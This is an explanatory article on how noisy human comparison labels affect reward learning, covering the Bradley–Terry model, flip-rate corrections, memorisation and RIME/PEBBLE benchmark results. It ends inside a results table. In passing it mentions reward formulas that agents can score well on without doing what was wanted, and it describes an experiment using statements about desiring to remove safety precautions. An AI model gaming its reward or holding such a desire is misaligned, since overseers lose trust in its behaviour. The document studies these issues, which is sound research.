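# How noise in human comparison labels affects learning speed and final performance

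## What is a comparison label, and what makes one noisy?

Learning from comparisons is a way to train an AI system without writing down a formula for success. People look at pairs of things the system has done and pick the better one. Researchers have trained simulated robots, game-playing programs and language models this way. Each pick is a comparison label, which many papers call a "preference label". It is a judgement of which of two items is better, or which of two states is closer to a goal. People get some of these judgements wrong. These errors may only slow training, or they may also leave the system worse at its task however long it trains.

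In *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023), volunteers gave such labels to help a simulated robot arm learn to open a sliding cabinet, a microwave and a hinged cabinet. A web page showed two states of the kitchen, and the volunteer clicked a button for the one closer to the finished task, or a third button to skip the pair if they could not decide. The 109 volunteers gave 2,678 labels, and a batch of 30 took under two minutes on average, or about four seconds a label.

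Mistakes are easy to make at that pace. Suppose one picture shows the sliding cabinet open and the arm far from everything, while the other shows the cabinet shut and the arm resting on the microwave. A volunteer who looks only at the arm will pick the second picture, although the first is further along. Label noise means that a label differs from the one that the true reward or the true distance to the goal would produce.

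### From labels to a reward model

The system in training is an agent, a program that receives an observation at each step and chooses an action. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment also returns a number at each step, called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. But nobody has a good formula for calculating a reward for scrambling an egg from a robot's sensor readings, and a rough formula can lead to behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted.

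Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the missing reward formula with a learned one. Their method runs three processes at the same time. The agent acts, and a standard algorithm updates its policy to maximise predicted reward. The software picks pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour and sends them to a person to compare. It also fits a neural network, the reward model, to all the comparisons collected so far, and the network's output is the predicted reward. Contractors gave 700 labels per task for most of the simulated robotics tasks and 5,500 per Atari game.

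In this design, a wrong label affects the policy only indirectly, by shifting the reward model whose output the policy is trained to maximize. Torne and colleagues instead used their labels to fit a goal selector, a model that only chooses which previously visited state the agent should explore from next.

The main reason to ask for comparisons instead of scores is that people are more consistent when they compare, although a score from one to ten would seem to carry more information. Christiano and colleagues found this especially on continuous control tasks, where predicting comparisons also worked much better than predicting scores. On Atari, neither was consistently better. Two later studies outside robotics also favor comparisons. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, the rank correlation between each annotator and the group consensus ran from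 0.78 to 0.92 for pairwise choices and from 0.71 to 0.87 for scores. The scorers used the scale very differently. One gave the extreme marks, 1 or 5, to 10% of items, and another gave them to 81%. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports that annotators were faster and agreed more when comparing than when rating.

The drawback is that a single comparison records only which option won, not by how much. Estimating the margin requires a statistical model.

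### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual choice is a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, a close relative of the Elo ratings used in chess. Give each item a score R. For a clip, R is the sum of the rewards over its steps. The probability that a person prefers A to B is then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

If clip A has a score of 2 and clip B has a score of 1, the probability of preferring A is exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)), which is about 7.39 / 10.11, or 0.73. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so scores of 12 and 11 also give 0.73. A gap of 3 gives 0.95, and a gap of zero gives 0.5.

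In practice, the scores are unknown and have to be estimated from the labels. The training algorithm adjusts the reward model to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which for a single label is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer the person chose. With the scores above, the loss is 0.31 for a label for A and 1.31 for a label for B. Training on a label for A widens the gap between the two scores and training on a label for B narrows it, with the less probable label having the larger effect. If 100 people compare this pair and 73 choose A, these effects balance when the predicted probability of A is 0.73, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.

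Some disagreement is useful because it makes it possible to estimate how large the gap between A and B is. If all 100 people chose A, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew, and only other constraints on the model would keep the gap from growing without limit. A tie counts in the loss as half a label for each side, and the data excludes pairs that a person marks as impossible to compare.

### How labels go wrong

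The simplest model of human error uses the same formula but multiplies every score by a number β, the rationality constant, before taking the exponential. When two scores differ by 1, a labeler gives the right answer 73% of the time if β is 1 and 95% of the time if β is 3. At β = 0 the answers are random, and as β grows they approach perfect accuracy. Under this model, errors are most common when the two scores are close, which is usually where they matter least. A value of β means little without knowing the scale of the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect as doubling β.

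Under uniform noise, every label has the same probability ε, the flip rate, of being reversed, whether the two clips are nearly identical or one shows a robot walking and the other a robot on its back. Christiano and colleagues included similar noise in their reward model. They assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people make mistakes at some constant rate even when the right answer is obvious. A random answer is right half the time, so this amounts to a flip rate of 5%.

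People may also be short-sighted and judge a clip mostly by how it ends. The standard way to simulate this is to multiply each step's reward by γ raised to the number of steps remaining, with γ a little below 1. Suppose clip A earns a reward of 1 on each of its first 11 steps out of 20, and clip B earns 1 on each of its last 10. A is better, with a total reward of 11 to B's 10. But with γ at 0.9, the weighted totals are 2.7 for A and 6.5 for B, so a short-sighted judge picks B, and does so every time if there is no randomness in their choices.

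Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, put these three errors into a scripted teacher, a program that answers comparisons from a known reward with errors added on purpose. B-Pref is a benchmark of two simulated walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Its teacher handles a pair of clips in a fixed order:

1. If both clips earn less than a set threshold, it returns no label.
2. If the two totals differ by less than another threshold, it returns a tie.
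3. Otherwise it draws a winner from the Bradley–Terry formula, with β and γ included.
4. It reverses that answer with probability ε.

Lee and colleagues changed one setting at a time, which gives six named teachers.

| Teacher | β | γ | ε | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | infinite | 1 | 0 | Picks the clip with the higher true reward |
| Stoc | 1 | 1 | 0 | Picks at random, favouring the better clip according to the gap |
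| Mistake | infinite | 1 | 0.1 | Picks the better clip, then reverses one label in ten on average |
| Myopic | infinite | 0.9 | 0 | Picks the clip with the better ending |
| Skip | infinite | 1 | 0 | As Oracle, but gives no label when both clips are poor |
| Equal | infinite | 1 | 0 | As Oracle, but declares a tie when the clips are close |

Unlike Skip and Equal, Stoc and Mistake sometimes name the wrong winner, and learning often suffered badly under them. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) still used both to test a robot-learning method in *Residual Reward Models*. Real people presumably combine several faults, so *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) applies all five departures from the Oracle to every query. If Stoc labels a pair correctly 73% of the time, adding a 10% flip rate lowers that to about 68%, because 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.27 is about 0.68.

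When a label compares two states by their distance to a goal, the noise can be in the judged distances. Torne and colleagues' scripted teacher adds Gaussian error to the distances before comparing them. In their four-room maze, the start is about 1.6 units from the goal and neighbouring rooms are about 0.5 apart. If the error has a standard deviation of 1 and is independent for each state, the teacher gets about 36% of comparisons wrong when one state is 0.5 closer than the other, and about 13% wrong when the difference is 1.6. This resembles the β model, in which errors also become rarer as the difference grows.

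*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) generalizes these simple recipes with a function N that takes the two clips and returns the probability that the teacher reverses the correct label. The noise is uniform if N is constant and structured if N varies from pair to pair. By this definition, the β model is itself structured noise, though a mild and well-understood case.

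Li and colleagues proposed several harsher kinds of label noise. The probability that a label is flipped can rise as two clips look more alike, or depend on how much force the robot's joints apply, since jerky motion is hard to judge. A teacher may also miss a small but decisive detail, such as a football barely visible in the frame. Another version flips the labels of the pairs for which the reward model predicts the smallest difference in reward, so the affected pairs change as the model learns. This means two sets of labels can both be 20% wrong and have almost no wrong pairs in common, so the error rate alone describes a data set poorly.

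The same distinction appears in work on language models, where people compare two answers to a prompt. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the flip probability depend on the content and on how the two answers relate. One reason to do so, given in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), is that complex or ambiguous prompts draw more disagreement. Noise can also depend on who is answering. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) extends the Bradley–Terry model with a competence for each worker, in effect a personal β. A worker who clicks at random has a β of zero, and one who deliberately picks the worse item has a negative β.

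Systematic bias is error in the same direction across people and repeated questions. The simulated robotics tasks that Christiano and colleagues used normally penalize large joint torques. People can't see torque in a video, so adding more viewers would not have supplied that part of the reward, and the researchers removed the penalty. Such bias does not always hurt training. On a task with a four-legged robot, people were instructed to prefer clips in which it was "standing upright". Their labels trained the robot better than error-free labels computed from the true reward, apparently because the hint made the task easier to learn.

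### Slower, or worse?

"Noise hurts learning" can mean at least three things: the learner needs more labels to reach a given level, it does worse on a fixed budget of labels and training, or it would do worse even with unlimited labels and training. Most experiments measure performance on a fixed budget. B-Pref reports the true reward earned with a set number of queries, as a fraction of what the same kind of algorithm earns when it trains on the true reward. Cao and colleagues report success after 300,000 or 500,000 environment steps.

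Learning speed also needs a unit, because a method that takes few environment steps can require many labels. Torne and colleagues varied how often they asked for labels, from after every episode to after every 500 episodes. Asking more often reduced the number of environment steps needed to succeed but increased the number of labels needed.

A formula from a different setting helps to separate speed from end point. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted learning curves for language models trained on mathematics problems with checkable answers, so their work does not concern label noise. With C for the computing spent, and a starting performance of zero for simplicity, the curve is

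performance = A / [1 + (C_mid / C)^B]

Here A is the ceiling, C_mid is the amount of compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. In an invented example, two learners both have B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 0.6 and a C_mid of 1,000, and the second has a ceiling of 0.9 and a C_mid of 2,000. After 500 units of compute, they have reached 0.20 and 0.18. After 1,000, both have reached exactly 0.30, so an experiment that stopped there would find no difference. After 10,000, they have reached 0.55 and 0.75. Khatri and colleagues saw real cases of this, in which methods that looked better on small budgets ended up lower on large ones.

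A low score on a fixed budget could therefore mean either that noise slowed learning or that it lowered the best performance the agent can reach. Distinguishing the two requires longer runs or an independent reason to think that limit has changed. Even a persistent gap may not come from wrong labels. Christiano and colleagues trained Atari agents on error-free synthetic labels and compared them with agents trained on the true reward. On Seaquest and Qbert, the agents trained on labels learned more slowly but eventually came near the others' level. On Space Invaders and Breakout, they never caught up.

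## When does noise only raise the number of labels needed, and when does it change what is learned?

With unlimited labels, random variation would average out, and a learner could measure exactly how often each option wins. Noise only slows learning if the learner would still infer the right reward from those win rates. Otherwise, more labels produce a more precise estimate of the wrong reward.

### Flips at a constant rate

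Suppose that people would choose A over B with probability p, and that some error then reverses each label with probability ε. A recorded label for A can arise in two ways. Either it was for A and survived, which has probability (1 − ε)p, or it was for B and got reversed, which has probability ε(1 − p). The probability q of seeing a label for A is therefore

q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

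Subtracting one half from both sides gives q − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½), so flips shrink every majority's margin by the same factor. At a flip rate of 20%, a 60–40 split becomes 56–44, and a 90–10 split becomes 74–26. As long as ε is under one half, the option favored by most of the true preferences also gets most of the labels.

A smaller majority takes more labels to detect. In a sample of n labels, the share for A varies around q with a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)/n), which for close comparisons is about 1/(2√n) with or without flips. If flips cut the majority to 60% of its size, the standard deviation must also fall to 60% of its size for the majority to be detected as reliably. The standard deviation is proportional to 1/√n, so this takes 1/0.6², or about 2.8, times as many labels. In general, flipping a fraction ε of labels multiplies the number needed by 1/(1 − 2ε)².

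| Flip rate | Share of the majority that remains | Labels needed, relative to no flips |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 1.6 |
| 20% | 60% | 2.8 |
| 30% | 40% | 6.3 |
| 40% | 20% | 25 |
| 45% | 10% | 100 |

For the 60–40 pair, about 65 clean labels give a 95% chance that the majority is right. At a flip rate of 20%, reaching the same chance takes about 185 labels.

These factors are approximations for close comparisons. When p is 0.95, clean labels hardly vary, so flips add a lot of variation. At a flip rate of 20%, estimating p equally precisely then takes about ten times as many labels, rather than 2.8 times. Only a few labels are still needed to see which option is better, so most of the extra labels go toward learning how much better it is. In practice, nobody labels one pair 65 times. A reward model pools the labels of many similar pairs, and experiments are needed to test whether the table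 predicts how many extra labels noise requires in control tasks.

### Right order, wrong distances

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two items' scores equals the log-odds that the first is preferred to the second, ln(p / (1 − p)). In an example with three items, A scores 2 above B, B scores 2 above C, and 20% of the labels are flipped.

| Comparison | True gap | Win rate without flips | Win rate with flips | Observed gap |
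|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | 88% | 73% | 0.99 |
| B over C | 2 | 88% | 73% | 0.99 |
| A over C | 4 | 98% | 79% | 1.32 |

In a Bradley–Terry model, the gap between A and C must equal the A–B gap plus the B–C gap, which is about 1.97. The observed gap is only 1.32, so no three scores fit all three comparisons. Flipped labels shrink large gaps more than small ones because they cap the win rate. Even an item that would always win without flips gets only 80% of the labels, which corresponds to a gap of 1.39.

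Training settles on a compromise that depends on which pairs people compared. With equal numbers of labels for all three pairs, the best fit puts neighbours 0.79 apart. The scores are too close together but still evenly spaced, as they should be. If people compare only A with C and B with C, the model can fit both win rates perfectly, with C at 0, B at 0.99 and A at 1.32. A's true lead over C is twice B's, but the learned reward makes it only a third larger.

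This matters when an agent adds up rewards over many steps. Suppose states A, B and C truly earn 4, 2 and 0 per step. A route with two steps in A and three in C earns 8, and one with three steps in B and two in C earns 6. The learned reward ranks the three states correctly but gives the first route 2.64 and the second 2.96, so a policy that maximises it takes the worse route. More labels of the same kind won't fix this. With clean labels, any choice of pairs that connects the three states would eventually give the right scores.

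For a single choice, ranking the options correctly is enough to find the best one. But language-model training usually adds a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the size of the rewards also matters. When flipped labels shrink the rewards, the penalty counts for relatively more and the model changes less than it should. Mixed noise can distort rewards further, and in *To Go Far, Go Together* the rewards learned under it had a substantially different shape from error-free ones.

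### Correcting for a known flip rate

If the flip rate is known, the reward model's predictions can account for it, as Christiano and colleagues did by assuming 10% of answers were random. For a 20% flip rate, the predicted win rate becomes 0.2 + 0.6 × (the Bradley–Terry probability). True gaps of 2 and 4 then give the 73% and 79% win rates in the labels, so the three items fit again.

Another remedy leaves the prediction alone and changes the loss. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, worked it out for ordinary classification. With L(label) for the usual loss and the same flip rate in both directions, the corrected loss is

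L_corrected(label) = [(1 − ε) L(label) − ε L(opposite label)] / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over the random flips, the corrected loss equals the loss on the correct label. The learner receives the correct label with probability 1 − ε and the opposite one with probability ε. In the average, the terms for the opposite label cancel, and the coefficients of the loss on the correct label add up to [(1 − ε)² − ε²] / (1 − 2ε), which is 1.

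For the earlier clips with scores of 2 and 1, the usual losses of 0.31 and 1.31 become −0.02 and 1.65 at ε = 0.2. Weighted 80–20, they average 0.31 again, but the difference between them has grown from 1 to 1.67, and at a flip rate of 40% it would be 5. Each label therefore shifts the average more, in whichever direction it points, so a stable average takes more labels.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, applied this correction to direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats τ log(π / π₀) as the reward of an answer, where π is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, π₀ is the probability under the starting model, and τ is a constant. It then puts these rewards into the Bradley–Terry loss. Chowdhury and colleagues replaced that loss with the corrected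 one and proved that the average true reward falls short of the best policy's by at most an amount of order

[1 / (1 − 2ε)] × √(d / n)

where n is the number of labels and d the number of parameters. Keeping the bound fixed as flips increase takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, the same factor as for a single close pair.

The proof needs strong assumptions. It assumes that label flips are independent and share one known rate below one half, and that the true preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. It also assumes that scores are linear in fixed features, as if training changed only the network's last layer, and that features and parameters are bounded. The starting model's answers must vary enough to reveal the effect of every feature. For a full neural network, the bound contains an error term that does not vanish with more data.

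In a test with 10,000 pairs of film reviews, Chowdhury and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels and trained a small language model to write positive reviews. After 1,000 steps, ordinary DPO reached an average score of 0.88, and the corrected version reached 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. Both used the same noisy labels, so a shortage of labels can't explain the difference. Conservative DPO, a popular alternative that counts each label as 1 − ε of a vote for the recorded winner and ε of a vote for the loser, scored 0.83. The noise has already shrunk the majorities, and splitting votes shrinks them again, which would explain its lower score. But when they trained a separate reward model and then used reinforcement learning, the conservative loss beat the ordinary one, 0.87 to 0.78, and the corrected loss reached 0.94.

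In general, no method can avoid the need for extra labels. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, studied people who reverse some of their own answers at random to keep their true preferences private. For linear reward models and large samples, they proved a lower limit on the error of any estimator, which implies the same 1/(1 − 2ε)² growth in labels, up to a constant factor. For the first remedy, building the flips into the prediction, they could bound the error only for flip rates below a threshold, which falls as the largest possible reward gap grows. All of this applies to comparisons, and noisy rewards that mark a single answer right or wrong need a separate theory.

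### When more labels do not help

The estimate of how many extra labels are needed holds only if asking again brings new information. But a person who misreads a picture may misread it the same way next time, and a labelling program may give the same answer every time. *Noisy Sorting Without Resampling* (Braverman and Mossel, 2007) studies such persistent errors. In its model, n items have a true order, each pair has a single fixed answer, and each answer is wrong with some probability below one half, independently of the others.

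When repeating a comparison always returns the same answer, right or wrong, no method can recover the true order of n items for large n. Only the direct comparison between two neighbours in the ranking can show which is higher, since every other item should beat both or lose to both. If that answer is wrong, repeating the comparison can't correct it. If errors were independent across repeats, repeating each comparison a number of times proportional to log n would be enough to sort the whole list correctly with high probability, as *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) explains.

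Persistent errors move items only a short way from their true positions, though. For an order that gets k pairs wrong to match the answers as well as the true order does, at least half of the answers on those pairs must be wrong. At a flip rate of 20%, the chance of this is at most 17% for 10 pairs and about 0.01% for 50. Braverman and Mossel proved that in the order that best matches the answers, the average item is a bounded number of places from its true position, however long the list, and the worst-placed item is on the order of log n places away. Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues (2025) proved in *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults* that no algorithm can improve on these bounds by more than a constant factor. The loss is therefore permanent, but it is small in a long list if errors on different pairs are independent.

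A large experiment with reward models is consistent with this. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, took true scores from a large reward model and used the Bradley–Terry formula to draw one fixed label for each of 300,000 pairs of answers. Of these labels, 33.6% differed from the error-free ones. They trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 labels and used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers. With M labels, the improvement in the true score grew roughly as √(log M), the same form as with error-free labels. Their theory for an idealised version of the task also gives the same long-run growth with and without this noise.

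Aouad and colleagues fitted a separate starting level and slope to each condition, so the match shows that noisy labels keep helping but doesn't show that they are as good as clean ones. Another limit is that Bradley–Terry errors are less harmful than uniform flips, because they fall mostly on pairs whose items are close in quality.

Errors that mostly favor one side are worse. Suppose people lean towards the picture on the right, so they choose wrongly 30% of the time when the left picture is better but only 10% of the time when the right one is. If A is always on the left and is truly preferred in a fraction p of comparisons, it gets 0.1 + 0.6p of the labels, so p must exceed two thirds for A to win a majority. At p = 0.6, A gets only 46% of the labels, and collecting more labels won't correct the result.

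Putting A on a random side fixes this. The two error rates then average to a uniform flip rate of 20%, which raises the number of labels needed but preserves the order. Natarajan and colleagues also give a corrected loss for unequal error rates, which works if the rates are known and add up to less than 1. Neither method helps when all the labelers lack the same information, like the viewers who could not see the torque in a robot's joints.

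Flip rates above one half reverse the majority. A rate of 60% leaves as much information in the labels as a rate of 40%, because (1 − 2ε)², where ε is the flip rate, is the same for both. At 60%, however, most labels are wrong. Reversing every label would fix this if the rate were known to be above one half. A high rate on a few pairs can be harder to notice. If 90% of the pairs have a flip rate of 5% and the other 10% have a rate of 90%, the average is only 13.5%. A uniform rate of 13.5% would preserve every majority, but in this data set a tenth of the majorities are reversed.

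*When Human Preferences Flip* addresses this with a loss that uses an estimate of the probability that each pair's label was flipped. A pair with an estimate of one half has no effect on training, and above one half the loss can train the model towards the opposite of the recorded label. The method depends on accurate estimates, which are difficult to get from the same noisy labels.

### Memorising wrong labels

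Most data sets have only one label per pair, so wrong labels are outnumbered only if the model pools similar pairs. A large network may have enough parameters to fit every label separately. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reports that standard networks learned random image labels perfectly, with no change to the training settings. When only some of the labels were random, the networks fitted those too, and as the share of random labels grew, their error on new images rose towards 90%, the error rate of guessing among ten classes.

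The same networks do well on new images when trained on correct labels, even though they fit those labels perfectly too. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) discusses why a perfect fit is so often harmless. Fitting wrong labels perfectly is harmful, because a reward model that has memorised a reversed comparison gives the worse item the higher score, and further training widens the gap. *CleanRM* (2026) similarly argues that when labels rate one answer at a time, the wrong labels dominate the direction of training on items with high error rates.

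The corrected loss does not prevent this. On a single label at a flip rate of 20%, the ordinary loss levels off near zero as the score gap grows, but the corrected loss keeps falling by about a third of a point for every extra point of gap. A network that can treat each pair separately can therefore keep lowering the corrected loss by widening the gap in favor of every label, right or wrong. The guarantees of Natarajan and colleagues reflect this danger, since they weaken as the model can represent a richer set of functions relative to the amount of data.

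Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured memorisation in reward models trained on real preferences. They trained the same one-billion-parameter model on 25 overlapping subsets of the data, with each pair in 20 of the subsets and not in the other five. They then compared how much probability the model gave to a pair's recorded winner when it had trained on that pair and when it had not. A large difference means the model had to see that pair to predict the recorded winner.

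Most pairs showed little difference, because the models usually predicted them well either way. Memorisation was strongest where people had expressed a clear preference, not on the difficult pairs where memorising might be useful. The models also picked up shortcuts, such as the style of the chatbot that wrote an answer. Verhoeven and colleagues did not add wrong labels, so their results don't show how often reward models memorise mistakes. But the results do suggest that real reward models only partly pool their labels in the way the simple theory assumes.

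One defence is to give less weight to labels that look wrong. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested this on a language model with randomly flipped labels. Against DPO trained on clean labels, ordinary DPO won 45.9% of comparisons when 10% of its labels were flipped and 34.5% when 30% were flipped. The weighted version won between 53% and 55% at every flip rate tested. It reduces the weight of suspect labels instead of reversing them because at most half of the labels it flagged had actually been flipped.

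### Guarantees for short training runs

Another defence is to stop training before the model fits individual labels. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) analyses this case for DPO and two related methods. Its theory covers a limited number of training steps, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value.

They assume that the model represents each prompt as a vector and that the vectors form two clusters, each around its own direction. One response is right for the first cluster and the other response for the second. If the clusters are tight and far enough apart, the error rate on new prompts has an upper bound that is exponentially small in the number of dimensions and does not depend on the flip rate, provided that

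ε ≤ ½ − (a constant) × √(log N / N)

where N is the number of labels and the constant depends on how tight the clusters are. The required distance from one half is about eight times smaller with 100,000 labels than with 1,000. For looser clusters, the number of labels needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)², apart from logarithmic factors. At a flip rate of exactly one half, the expected error is one half, as it must be.

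Im and Li then trained all the parameters of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on two sets of statements, flipping labels at rates from 0 to 50%. One set was about a desire to remove safety precautions, and the other was about a willingness to make acausal trades, which are deals between parties that cannot communicate. The model's representations of the two kinds of statement within each set were over three times as far apart in the trade set. Accuracy also held up to higher flip rates in that set, while in the safety set it began an almost linear decline much sooner. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated the statements better and tolerated more noise, and a smaller model did worse on both.

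So the same flip rate can do almost no harm on one data set and a lot of harm on another, even with the same model and method. The guarantee also applies only to independent flips in a fixed data set, and only to how often the model picks the better of two responses. In the example with two routes, the learned reward would rank every pair of single states correctly, but the agent would still take the worse route.

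## How much do wrong labels hurt reinforcement learning on a learned reward?

In a control task, the agent's behaviour determines which clips a teacher can compare, the comparisons shape the reward model, and the reward model changes the agent's behaviour. An early mistake can therefore affect later data, an effect that the theory for fixed data sets leaves out. Researchers measure the damage by training agents in simulation with a scripted teacher that reverses a known share of its labels.

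### An early benchmark

Much of this work goes back to B-Pref, the 2021 benchmark whose Mistake teacher reverses 10% of its labels. Lee and colleagues used it to test two methods, PrefPPO and PEBBLE. Both first reward the agent, without using labels, for reaching states unlike those it has already visited. Without this pre-training, the first clips would show mostly random movement, and the reward model would learn very little from comparisons between them. PrefPPO, an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method, discards its experience after each round of policy updates. PEBBLE stores all of the agent's experience and recalculates the stored rewards whenever the reward model changes, so it can learn more from each environment step.

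The tasks were to make a two-legged robot walk (Walker), make a four-legged robot walk (Quadruped), and make a robot arm press a button (Button-press) or sweep an object into a hole (Sweep-into). Lee and colleagues ran each combination of task, method and teacher ten times and reported the average of the middle half of the runs to limit the effect of unusually good or bad ones. Both methods did fairly well with teachers that never name the wrong winner, but often did poorly with the Mistake teacher. Label smoothing, which trains the reward model towards 95% confidence in each recorded winner instead of 100%, barely helped on Walker.

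This result describes two methods from 2021 with no real defence against wrong labels, though later papers often cite it as evidence that a 10% flip rate is enough to ruin learning. The damage also varies a lot between tasks. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tested PEBBLE again. On the walking tasks, a 10% flip rate lowered PEBBLE's return, out of a possible 1,000, from 877 to 749 on Walker and from 620 to 292 on Quadruped. On Button-press, its success rate fell only from 100% to 93%.

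### How RIME filters labels

RIME is a version of PEBBLE that tries to find the wrong labels and keep them out of training. It relies on neural networks' tendency to learn patterns shared by many examples before memorising the exceptions. If most labels are right, a label that contradicts the reward model's prediction is therefore more likely than average to be wrong.

RIME measures the contradiction by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the label and the prediction. For a label that names a winner, this equals the label's cross-entropy loss. At each update of the reward model, RIME sorts the labels collected so far:

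1. If a label's divergence is below a lower threshold, RIME trains on it as it stands.
2. If the divergence is above an upper threshold of 3 ln 10, or about 6.9, RIME reverses the label and trains on the reversed version. A label goes over this threshold when the model gives the recorded winner less than one chance in a thousand.
3. RIME leaves out any label between the two thresholds, but tests it again at the next update.

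The lower threshold comes from a short argument. Suppose that every correct label has a loss of at most ρ. The model then gives every right answer a probability of at least exp(−ρ), and every wrong answer a probability of at most 1 − exp(−ρ). A reversed label must therefore have a divergence of at least

−ln(1 − exp(−ρ)) ≈ −ln ρ + ρ/2

When ρ is 0.1, the model gives every right answer a probability of at least 90%, and every reversed label has a divergence of at least 2.35. Any threshold between 0.1 and 2.35 would separate the correct labels from the reversed ones perfectly. As the model gets less accurate, ρ rises and the gap narrows until it closes when ρ reaches 0.69, the loss of a model that is guessing.

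In practice, nobody knows which labels are correct, so RIME sets ρ to the largest loss among the labels it trained on at the previous update. It also adds a margin to the threshold, because the agent keeps producing new behaviour on which the model may predict badly even when the label is right. The margin starts at three standard deviations of the divergences and shrinks to one standard deviation. By the end of training, the lower threshold had settled at 0.97 on Walker, which keeps a label if the model gives the recorded winner at least a 38% chance, and at 0.71 on Button-press, where the minimum is 49%.

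A filter like this needs a reasonable reward model from the beginning, but PEBBLE starts its labelled training with a random one. It also resets the critic, the network that estimates how much reward will follow from an action, and the new critic then learns from the noisy reward. Cheng and colleagues found that performance dropped sharply at this point, as the policy lost what it had gained in pre-training. RIME instead trains the reward model during pre-training to predict the reward for reaching unfamiliar states. It then carries the policy, critic and reward model over into labelled training.

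### Results on a fixed label budget

Cheng and colleagues held the number of labels constant and raised the flip rate to isolate the effect of noise. Each figure below is an average of five runs, showing returns for the walking tasks and success rates for the robot-arm tasks. In Hammer, the arm has to hammer a screw into a wall.

| Task and number of labels | Method | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
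|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 500 | RIME | 909 | 806 | 493 |
| | PEBBLE | 749 | 490 | 230 |
| Quadruped, 2,000 | RIME | 484 | 400 | 117 |
| | PEBBLE | 292 | 171 | 125 |
| Button-press, 10,000 | RIME | 99.9% | 92.2% | 38.8% |
| | PEBBLE | 93.1% | 21.6% | 17.8% |
| Hammer, 20,000 | RIME | 46.5% | 41.2% | 1.8% |
| | PEBBLE | 36.6% | 20.0% | 15.7% |

RIME's performance drops fairly little as the flip rate rises from 10% to 20%, then a great deal from 20% to 30%. At 30%, it does no better than PEBBLE on Quadruped and Hammer. The reward model is probably too inaccurate at that point to identify which labels to discard, because it is trained on so few labels and so many of them are wrong.

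Individual runs differ widely from these averages. On Hammer at a 10% flip rate, RIME's success rate has a standard deviation of 44 percentage points, almost as large as the mean. This suggests that some runs nearly always succeeded while others nearly always failed, so an average over five runs is only a rough estimate.

RIME's main learning curves look better than the results in this table, but they use more labels at higher flip rates. On Walker, Cheng and colleagues used 500 labels for flip rates below 20% and 1,000 for rates of 20% and above. On Hammer, they used 20,000 labels at the lowest rates and 80,000 at 30%. The curves are useful for comparing methods at the same flip rate, but they understate how much noise hurts when the number of labels is fixed.

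RIME beat PEBBLE on five of six tasks and matched it on Cheetah, a running task, when scores were averaged over five flip rates up to 30%, with ten runs at each rate. PEBBLE beat three later methods, SURF, RUNE and MRN, on every task. SURF, designed to need fewer labels, averaged 211 on Walker, compared with 692 for PEBBLE. It creates extra training labels from its reward model's predictions, which Li and colleagues suggest could amplify the teacher's errors.

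### Does doubling the labels make up for the noise?

Cheng and colleagues also doubled the number of labels while holding the flip rate constant. At a 30% flip rate, this raised RIME's return from 493 to 741 on Walker and from 117 to 301 on Quadruped, and its success rate on Button-press from 38.8% to 80.0%. The gains were much smaller at a 20% flip rate, where RIME was already doing well.

These results let us test the predicted effect of noise. If flips only reduce the effective number of labels, n labels with a flip rate of ε should be as useful as about n(1 − 2ε)² clean ones. Doubling the number of labels should then roughly cancel a rise in the flip rate from 10% to 20%, or from 20% to 30%. In the table below, N is the original number of labels for each task, and the first row gives the predicted equivalent number of clean labels.

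| | N labels, 10% flipped | 2N labels, 20% flipped | N labels, 20% flipped | 2N labels, 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth in clean labels | 0.64N | 0.72N | 0.36N | 0.32N |
| RIME, Walker | 909 | 894 | 806 | 741 |
| RIME, Quadruped | 484 | 477 | 400 | 301 |
| RIME, Button-press | 99.9% | 93.4% | 92.2% | 80.0% |
| PEBBLE, Walker | 749 | 656 | 490 | 431 |
| PEBBLE, Quadruped | 292 | 212 | 171 | 165 |
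| PEBBLE, Button-press | 93.1% | 26.2% | 21.6% | 22.0% |

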